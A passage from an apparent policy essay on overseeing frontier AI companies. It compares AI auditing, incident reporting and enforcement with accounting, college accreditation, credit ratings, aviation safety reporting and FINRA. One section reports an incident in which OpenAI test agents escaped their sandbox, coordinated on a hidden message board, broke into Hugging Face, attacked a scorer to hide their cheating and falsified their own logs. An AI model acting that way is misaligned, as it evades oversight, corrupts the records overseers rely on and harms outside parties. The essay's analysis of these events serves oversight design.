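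The board is now loosening its own rules. In June 2026 its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to change the inspections (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to judge their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The same month it published better inspection results for the six largest firms (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). In future years it will be hard to tell whether such results come from better audits or gentler inspections.

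The PCAOB is still a clear improvement on peer review. The body that inspects auditors must itself be overseen, and accountants' money no longer has much influence on that oversight, although elections do.

### ACICS and the colleges it approved

American colleges need accreditation before their students can get federal grants and loans. Colleges pay private accreditors for this, and the Department of Education decides which accreditors to recognize. So the state has final authority, as it does in accounting, but has rarely used it.

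The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) accredited 245 institutions, many of them for-profit, whose students received nearly $5 billion in federal aid in 2015. College executives sat on its council. ACICS accredited campuses of Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute, two chains that state and federal authorities accused of misleading students about their prospects, and kept approving them until the chains collapsed. The government later canceled $5.8 billion of debt for 560,000 former Corinthian students and $3.9 billion for 208,000 former ITT students.

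| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | Corinthian closes its last campuses |
| September 2016 | ITT closes |
| December 2016 | The Department of Education withdraws its recognition of ACICS |
| March 2018 | A judge rules that the department ignored evidence and must reconsider |
| April 2018 | A new education secretary restores the recognition for the time being |
| February 2020 | USA Today reports that ACICS had accredited a university in South Dakota with no sign of students or teachers |
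| June 2021 | The department withdraws recognition again |
| August 2022 | The department rejects ACICS's appeal |

Getting rid of one bad accreditor, ACICS, took more than seven years from Corinthian's collapse. A change of president and the department's carelessness in the first case caused part of the delay. Closing an accreditor also hurts colleges that have done nothing wrong, since every college that relied on ACICS had to find another accreditor within 18 months or lose its federal aid.

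ACICS was an extreme case, but leniency was common. GAO found that accreditors penalized about 8 percent of colleges and withdrew accreditation from about 1 percent between October 2009 and March 2014. Colleges with weak student outcomes, such as high dropout rates, were no more likely to be penalized than colleges with strong ones, although colleges in financial trouble were more likely to be. Accreditors had some excuse, because a college that admits poorly prepared students will have more dropouts even if it teaches well. However, an accreditor that acts mainly on weak finances does little for students at a profitable college that teaches them badly.

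### The certifier of PIP breast implants

In the European Union, manufacturers of riskier medical devices need a certificate from a "notified body," usually a private company that a national government has authorized. The manufacturer pays the notified body and can choose one from any member state. TÜV Rheinland, a German company, certified the French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), whose silicone breast implants about 300,000 women worldwide received.

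From 2001 PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and always announced its visits, so PIP had time to hide the silicone and clean up its records. In March 2010, after surgeons had reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing, French government inspectors examined the factory outside TÜV's schedule and discovered the fraud.

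TÜV Rheinland argued that it was a victim of the fraud too. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect a company's business records, although they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. PIP's purchase records might have shown that it was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. A French appeals court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021.

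The fees may have made TÜV less curious, but the more obvious failure was in the terms of its authorization, because a certifier could do everything the rules clearly required and still miss the fraud. The EU has since required surprise visits and sends teams of officials from several countries to examine the certifiers. An accreditor of AI auditors should likewise specify what an audit must include. It could, for example, require auditors to compare a company's computing bills with the models it has disclosed, which might reveal a large undisclosed model.

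### Competition among credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Before 2008, American law and many investors' own rules relied on these judgments, so a top rating opened the bond to investors who could not otherwise have bought it. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but since the 1970s borrowers have paid for most of them. A bank selling mortgage bonds could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one whose opinion it liked best.

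The federal commission that investigated the financial crisis found that in 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day and later downgraded 83 percent of them. Bad statistical models and falling house prices would have caused many mistakes even if investors, rather than issuers, had paid for the ratings, so the crisis alone doesn't prove that the fees were to blame.

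*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) provides better evidence. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and its rival S&P followed in 1974. In between, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging borrowers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Ratings rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the borrower, such as those that would bring in higher fees.

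Competition made this worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the rise of Fitch, a third agency, from the mid-1990s. In industries where Fitch gained more of the market, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

The Senate voted in 2010 to have a public board assign a credit rating agency to each new mortgage bond and similar securities, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. In the final law, Congress asked the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC never adopted it, and borrowers still choose and pay their rating agencies.

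### Licensed private regulators for AI

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license competing private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the results the regulators must achieve, and companies could switch between regulators.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, drew on their idea but made joining voluntary. His plan works as follows:

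1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body writes its own safety and security standards. An AI company can choose a body, which certifies the company and audits it every year.
3. A certified company can no longer be sued for damages when someone misuses its model to hurt people or destroy property. It loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
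4. The body can withdraw a company's protection for breaking the standards, and the commission can withdraw the license of a body that fails to do its job.

Ball argues that a single government regulator tends to add rules over time until compliance becomes too expensive, whereas a private body that did this would lose customers. Rival bodies could also try different methods. One might use AI agents to monitor companies continuously, while another might specialize in open models, which need different safeguards. Nobody knows yet how to oversee frontier AI well, which is one reason to try several methods at once.

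But the customers of these bodies would be AI companies, which would save money and time by choosing a lenient one. Competition improves a product when the buyer suffers if it is bad. A company that hires hackers to test its own defenses wants good hackers, but one that needs a certificate to escape lawsuits mostly wants the certificate. Hadfield and Clark expected companies to compare regulators by "the cost and efficiency of the services", and the easiest way for a regulator to reduce costs and work faster is to inspect less closely.

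They answer that the government would fix the required results, so regulators could compete only on how to reach them. This would work well for frequent harms such as fraud, where a regulator with lax methods would soon have worse figures than its rivals. It would work badly for an AI-assisted epidemic, because a careless regulator could have a clean record until the first one happened.

Ball's main safeguard is collective punishment. If the commission revokes a body's license, every company the body certified loses its protection from lawsuits, even those that behaved well. This gives companies a reason to avoid a body known for leniency.

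Suppose a lenient body saves a company $10 million a year in testing and delays, and losing the protection would cost it $50 million. The company should avoid the lenient body only if it expects more than a 20 percent chance each year that the commission will revoke the body's license. The Department of Education's treatment of ACICS suggests the real chance would be much lower. Revocation also gets harder to use as a lenient body becomes more popular. If the body had certified four of the six companies in the White House accord, revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so officials would probably look for a way to avoid it. Ball himself calls revocation a "blunt instrument". The commission would do better if it also had smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients.

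Protection from lawsuits also removes one of the few outside checks on a careless company, because victims can't easily sue it even when the private regulator has missed a problem. Ball thinks lawsuits are a poor way to govern a technology with so many uses, and he compares AI developers to phone companies, which don't pay for frauds that callers commit. He would accept weaker protection, for instance only for incidents that cause less than $500 million of property damage. That version is better because it leaves victims able to sue over the largest harms, where a mistake by the private regulator would matter most.

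### What California enacted

California considered something close to Ball's plan in SB 813 but passed much less. The bill came from Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). An early version would have given certified developers some protection in court, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A later version would have created a state AI safety commission. Amendments on August 24, 2026 removed the commission and the plan for state safety standards, according to a letter from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association that opposed the bill.

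Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on September 9, along with a companion bill, AB 1405 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how AI auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" and how they can lose that status. No company has to use one. If someone sues an AI company, an audit under an approved standard counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

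An auditor may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This rule misses the main problem, which is that an auditor whose fee is guaranteed this year may still want the company to hire it again next year. That incentive was enough to make auditors in Gujarat invent readings.

AB 1405 is stricter in one respect. From January 2029, auditors must join a public register before they can sell audits of whether an AI company's controls comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can remove an auditor for misconduct and refer the case to the attorney general. But registering mostly involves paying a fee and supplying information, so the register will show who the auditors are more than whether they are any good. Lawmakers weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. Earlier drafts barred auditors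 from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only stops them from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit.

OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), although it belongs to the Business Software Alliance. The alliance complained that SB 813 doesn't require auditors to have a minimum level of experience, accreditation under an existing system or independent proof that their methods work. The alliance is right that the law should require such proof. But requiring a long record of similar audits would be a mistake, because hardly anyone has audited a frontier AI company in depth, and the rule would mainly protect the few firms that have.

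Illinois will require audits from 2028, a year before California's register has to open. Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to study how the state could license verification organizations, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill early in 2027.

### Who should accredit AI auditors

SAFA plans to qualify auditors itself, which would make the chain of oversight circular. AI companies would fund SAFA, SAFA would approve the auditors, and the auditors would examine the AI companies. According to 李, the candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, though SAFA's founders may not have approached everyone on the list. Barnes knows as much about testing models as almost anyone, but METR would presumably want SAFA's approval, so she should have no part in deciding who gets it.

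Such conflicts are hard to avoid because there are few experts. Two people who worked on the California report by Ziosi and others had moved to frontier companies by the time it came out, Ball to OpenAI and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic. An accreditor that banned anyone with industry experience would not have enough knowledgeable staff. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off the board and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules are sensible, but given what happened with KPMG, an accreditor should also require a waiting period before its inspectors can join an auditor.

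Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Combining the two roles makes sense because an auditor that gets its work and money from the accreditor has less reason to please the AI company. But the accreditor would then have great power over a small profession, so auditors should be able to appeal its decisions to the supervising agency.

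Private experts can do most of the daily work of accreditation, such as writing the entrance tests, judging an auditor's methods and repeating some of its measurements. Brundage and colleagues also want separate endorsements for separate skills, which would help because few firms can do everything. Desai mentions that the AICPA, which ran the accountants' peer reviews before Enron, now offers checks of AI agents with a company called AIUC. Accountants are good at checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but most couldn't judge whether a model can help design a virus. California nonetheless exempts licensed accountants from some of its rules for AI auditors.

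The supervising agency should make the final decision to admit or expel an auditor, and the accreditor's money should come from a charge that neither the auditors nor the AI companies can withhold. The agency should also inspect the accreditor and publish how often the accreditor missed serious problems. With perhaps a dozen auditors, this would be far easier than the Department of Education's job with thousands of colleges.

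The accreditor should also train enough auditors that losing one would not disrupt audits. Until then, it could give new firms a provisional license for limited work supervised by an experienced team.

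## Reporting incidents

Even a good auditor sees only part of what happens at an AI company. Employees are often the first to notice a failure, and a reporting system should get what they know to someone who can use it.

An incident here means an event in which an AI model, or a mistake by the company running it, harms someone or intrudes on someone else's property. A near miss is the same kind of failure, but it stops short of harm. It is an incident if an agent escapes from a test and enters another company's computers, and a near miss if an engineer happens to notice the agent escaping and shuts it down first. Near misses are worth collecting because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

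Companies can use incident reports to avoid each other's mistakes, and officials and victims can use them to find out who was responsible. These two purposes conflict. An engineer who admits that she switched off a monitor to save time gives everyone else a useful warning, but she will probably keep quiet if she could lose her job for admitting it. Learning therefore works best when reports are confidential, while accountability requires names, disclosure and sometimes penalties.

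### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United shared the warning only inside the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

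The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting program in May 1975. But the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licenses. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as recognizing that this enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the program. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has expertise in aviation but cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

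NASA sends the part of the form with the reporter's name back to the reporter and destroys the original report after analyzing it. The FAA may not ask NASA who the reporter was. Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it will not fine the person or suspend their license as long as:

- the violation was accidental;
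- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, when the total passed two million. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it but can't order them to act. NASA had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge an X painted on the pavement because pilots might not have seen it in bad weather.

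The reporting system is good at finding hazards but can't measure how often they occur, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how safe flying is. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, most likely because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based only on how common a type of report is. Immunity probably also affects which incidents get reported. A pilot has a stronger reason to file after straying from the assigned altitude on a controller's radar than after an equally dangerous mistake that nobody saw.

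The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), sometimes cited as proof that voluntary reporting works, relies heavily on the state. Immunity attracts pilots only because the FAA could otherwise punish them. A voluntary AI body has no such penalties to waive, and it can't promise that a prosecutor will leave a reporter alone. Aviation also has a compulsory system for the worst events. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, and NASA, which runs ASRS, passes on any report of an accident or a crime with the reporter's name attached.

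### What hospital staff did not report

Hospital reporting systems caught only about 14 percent of the events that harmed Medicare patients, according to *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a January 2012 report from the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General.

The investigators knew about the other 86 percent because they had already found the events by reviewing medical records. For an earlier study, they had drawn a national sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses searched the patients' records for signs of trouble, such as an unplanned return to surgery, and doctors then judged whether the care had caused harm. That study found that 13.5 percent of Medicare patients suffered an adverse event in hospital (AHRQ PSNet, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*,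 2012). The investigators then asked the hospitals for any incident reports about these events.

All 189 hospitals had reporting systems, and their administrators relied heavily on them. But staff had reported only 40 of the roughly 300 events. *Tracking Adverse Events* (Levy, 2012) reports that hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 and changed their policies after 5.

Administrators said that staff had not reported 61 percent of all the events because they did not think the events were reportable. Another 25 percent went unreported even though staff usually reported events of that kind. Some employees may have been afraid of blame, but immunity would not have helped those who saw nothing to report. The inspector general recommended that federal agencies draw up a list of reportable events, which is sensible and would cost little. Somebody also has to keep checking the records, because otherwise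 a hospital will look safe when its staff are failing to report events.

### What AI companies tell each other

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, such as ways around a safeguard; threats, such as attempts to misuse or steal a model; and worrying new capabilities. If one company finds a trick that gets its chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, it can warn the others to check theirs.

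The Forum's information-sharing agreement resembles the exchange of operating experience that INPO runs for nuclear plants, and it could prevent the kind of failure that preceded the TWA crash. A company gives up little by warning rivals about an outside attacker who threatens them all. It has more reason to hesitate when the warning would reveal its own carelessness or a training method that a rival could copy, and the Forum can't compel it to share. The agreement also does little for outsiders, because members exchange the information among themselves. If an AI agent entered an outside company's computers, that company would still depend on the developer to tell it.

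### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have each put a legal duty on frontier developers to report serious incidents.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| What triggers a report | Injury or death after a model is stolen or escapes control; a catastrophe; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Similar events | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights |
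| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Who receives it | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the new office | No routine publication |
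| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's law partly copies California's. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 aligned some key definitions with California's but kept New York's much shorter deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that they also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. Both states apply their penalties to developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in revenue up to $300 million, or 3 percent.

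*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires companies to report only a narrow set of incidents. If someone steals a frontier model, the company must report it only if the theft leads to death or injury. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Reporting is therefore compulsory mainly after the harm has happened, when it is least useful as a warning.

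Only the trigger for deception can apply before anyone gets hurt. It requires that the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that New York uses nearly the same words.

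California exempts the reports from its public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Those summaries might reveal a growing danger that has not yet caused a reportable incident, but the companies carry out the assessments themselves.

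### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or to one another, but they found ways to get both, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data.

| Date | What people knew or did |
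|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that agents had caused; those in charge do not know about the message board |
| July 8 | With the tests running again, agents set up a new message board |
| July 11 to 13 | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
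| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | An alert about activity on its own network leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI discovers that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI employees had seen the warning signs about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know what its other team had seen. The hospitals had the same weakness, because people close to an event often didn't recognize that they should report it.

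OpenAI made its announcement a day after discovering its role, well within New York's 72-hour deadline, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference. A duty to report unauthorized internet access, with the deadline running from when any responsible employee saw it, would have been more useful. Officials could then have heard about the problem in early June, though they would still have had to understand its importance.

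California did not consider the break-in reportable. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That reading is too generous to OpenAI. The law excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, but this one was designed to test hacking. Outside investigators later found that the agents had tried to falsify the records of their actions. OpenAI might still have had no duty to report, since it could argue that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. But it could make that judgment privately, and the state would normally learn of the incident only if OpenAI decided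 it had to report.

The code of practice gives EU companies that follow it a clearer instruction. They have five days to report their model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and a model copying itself out of the company's systems. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The most capable models may spend months at this exempt stage.

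### What came out voluntarily

OpenAI disclosed a great deal without a legal duty. In its first statement, on July 21, it named its models as the cause. In updates a week later, it revealed that the models had also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services. Its staff described the agents' message board at a security conference on August 5. The 37-page report of August 26 included the embarrassing fact that an OpenAI team had seen trouble in May.

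The first statement was less complete. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, and did not mention the sightings in May. It also described the agents as trying to steal the answers to their test, a description that turned out to be mostly wrong.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) made the correction in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Over six days at OpenAI, they studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents already knew how to produce the answers, but they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked because they feared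 it would detect their cheating.

A company that believed the first explanation might try to prevent a repeat by hiding the answers better, but the agents would still have had a reason to attack the scorer. The investigators also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, making small changes in about 7 percent of the records examined. So although an AI company's logs are a richer source than a hospital's medical records, an investigator can't assume they are accurate.

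OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. It limited the period to June 26 through July 13, which left out the sightings in May and OpenAI's response after July 13. The investigators agreed not to examine OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. METR used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

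Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their choice was reasonable given that they wanted to understand the agents, and they learned things that no outsider could have learned without OpenAI's help. But the public also needed to know whether managers had ignored warnings, and investigators who depended on the company's goodwill were badly placed to find out.

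Members of Congress asked OpenAI for important records and got little, according to Mission Local. California's attorney general announced his own investigation and can go to court to get evidence.

A purely voluntary system would probably have produced most of the technical lessons, but it might not have revealed the break-in itself, because that news first came from the victim, Hugging Face. Once Hugging Face had announced the break-in and called in law enforcement, OpenAI had much less to gain by staying silent. A smaller victim might not have noticed the intrusion, or might never have learned where it came from.

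The evidence on whether companies report incidents without outside oversight is mixed. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. KQED points out that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and others does not show that their models have stayed contained.

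### Dividing the work

An industry body can run the reporting system for near misses and shared weaknesses. There will be far too many of these for a government office to handle well, since a company may run tens of thousands of agents at once and some will test their limits every day. People who build similar systems are also the best judges of which reports matter. The body should accept reports from individual employees as well as companies, as NASA does, because a manager may not want to file a report.

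Incident reports will be harder to keep confidential than in aviation. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides them among hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are only six large AI developers, so a few technical details may identify the company. Independent staff should therefore receive the reports and pass on only the lessons, so that competitors on the industry body's board never see the originals.

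The body also needs legal protection, because a court could order it to hand over its files. Congress dealt with this problem for hospitals in 2005. Reports that a hospital prepares for an approved patient safety organization, which can be private, generally can't be obtained or used in lawsuits, but the patient's medical records can. A similar rule for AI could protect an engineer's account of a near miss while leaving the company's logs available to investigators and victims.

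Reporting serious incidents to a public agency should be a legal duty. The duty should cover any case in which a model enters outsiders' computers without permission or someone steals a model, even if it happens during a test and nobody is hurt. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, so at least one large developer accepts that the present law is too weak. Ziosi and others list getting the government enough information on serious incidents among the tasks California still has to complete.

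A company should send a short first notice within 72 hours and add details as it learns them. The deadline should run from when its responsible staff knew of the incident or should have known, as it does for pilots. Otherwise, a company could delay reporting by not looking for incidents. The agency should make sure victims hear about the incident immediately, and it should publish the company's name and a summary once doing so would no longer help attackers. The penalty for hiding an incident should rise with the company's revenue.

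Like the FAA, the agency could also reduce penalties for honest mistakes that a company or employee reports promptly. It should not offer this leniency for deliberate violations or for incidents that harm outsiders. To find unreported incidents, auditors could search a random sample of agents' logs for reportable events and count how many the company had reported, much as the inspector general did with hospitals.

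SAFA's plan to write rules for reporting incidents fits the part of this arrangement meant for learning. Its founders could start collecting reports of near misses without waiting for Congress, and could agree by contract to notify any outsider whose systems their models enter. But a member with something serious to hide could break that promise, and SAFA would have no power to search its records.

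## Investigating and punishing violations

An enforcer needs the power to search a company's records against its will, judge whether the company broke a rule, fine it and exclude it from the market. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organization, holds all four powers, so it is the best test of how much enforcement a private body can do. Brokers hand over records and pay fines mainly because FINRA can put them out of business, which it can do only because federal law bars non-members from working as brokers.

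| Power | FINRA | A voluntary AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Compelling evidence | Demands records and testimony from members, and expels or bars those who refuse | Can ask for whatever the membership contract covers, but a member can resign instead |
| Judging | Its own panels decide, then the SEC and a federal court hear appeals | A panel decides if the members have agreed to accept its rulings |
| Fining | Members who want to stay in business pay | Can claim the money as a debt if the contract allows it |
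| Excluding from the market | An expelled firm can no longer legally trade for customers | An expelled company goes on selling its models |

### Where FINRA's power comes from

A government investigator can issue a subpoena, and a court can punish anyone who defies an order to obey it. FINRA has no subpoena power. *Regulatory Notice 25-11* explains that it can instead expel a firm or bar a person for refusing to answer its questions or answering them untruthfully. Member firms have registered staff in about 75 countries, some of which forbid people to answer foreign regulators, but FINRA makes no exception for such laws. A brokerage employee in Shanghai may therefore have to choose between obeying Chinese law and keeping a career in American finance. FINRA can't use these penalties against banks or customers, because they aren't members.

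The threat works because the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* makes it unlawful for a registered broker to trade most securities without belonging to a registered association, unless it trades only on an exchange it belongs to. The SEC can also suspend or revoke a broker's registration directly.

FINRA's fines also depend on the threat of exclusion from the industry. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that FINRA may not sue to collect them, so someone who has left the industry for good can leave a fine unpaid.

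A FINRA panel, which can include people from other brokerage firms, hears disputed cases. The losing side can appeal to a council within FINRA and then to the SEC, which sometimes overrules FINRA. In one case, the SEC set aside a bar and a $73,000 fine and sent the matter back to FINRA, which dismissed it (FINRA, 2025). FINRA also expelled Alpine Securities, a Utah firm that had charged customers an unfair $5,000 monthly fee and misused their assets (FINRA, 2025). Alpine appealed to the SEC in April 2025.

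The figures below come from FINRA's *Key Statistics* and, for 2025, from FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Fines and surrendered profits ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 | 77.6 |
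| Repayments to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |

FINRA expelled 20 of its roughly 3,200 member firms in six years and barred 1,289 people. It mostly removes individuals and leaves their employers in business. In 2025 it carried out 970 scheduled examinations of firms and worked on more than 6,500 investigations or examinations prompted by complaints or other warnings.

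FINRA's enforcement has been declining, though. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently from FINRA, found 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024 (InvestmentNews, *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*, 2026). Another legal analysis found that since 2020 formal actions against small firms had risen by more than 90 percent, while those against large firms had fallen by about 32 percent (InvestmentNews, *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire*, 2026). Small firms may break more rules, but they also have less money to fight a case.

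According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, its operating budget assumes that it will impose no fines, and its board can spend fine money only on certain purposes, such as new technology and investor education. An industry body overseeing AI should do the same, because a body that needed fines to pay its staff would have a financial reason to find violations.

### The dealers who judged dealers

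FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), was also backed by law, but it still failed badly in the early 1990s. The NASD ran the Nasdaq stock market, where competing dealers each offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one. The dealers' profit was the gap between the two prices, which investors paid. Dealers could quote prices in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents.

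Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap were one eighth. Christie and Schultz could not explain the pattern by trading volume or other ordinary causes, and asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

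Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using the missing prices on May 27, and the average gap fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers did the same on the next trading day.

The NASD had known about the practice for four years. Its trading committee discussed it in June 1990, when one member called it an "ethic", and left the matter to a trade association. In 1992 a senior executive described the practice in a memo to the NASD's management, adding that dealers put pressure on anyone who offered a better price, but nobody investigated. After the academics published, the NASD denied the problem and paid for research to discredit them. Its contract with one outside economist gave it the right to stop publication for $1,000.

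All this comes from the SEC's 1996 report, which also explains why the NASD's staff did so little. They needed permission from committees of industry members to bring a disciplinary case, so the industry could veto any case. Between 1991 and 1994 the NASD brought only six formal cases against the larger firms for refusing to trade at the prices they had quoted. It brought 13 in 1995, after learning that the SEC was worried about the problem. Meanwhile it devoted considerable resources to pursuing small firms whose use of an automatic trading system cost the dealers money.

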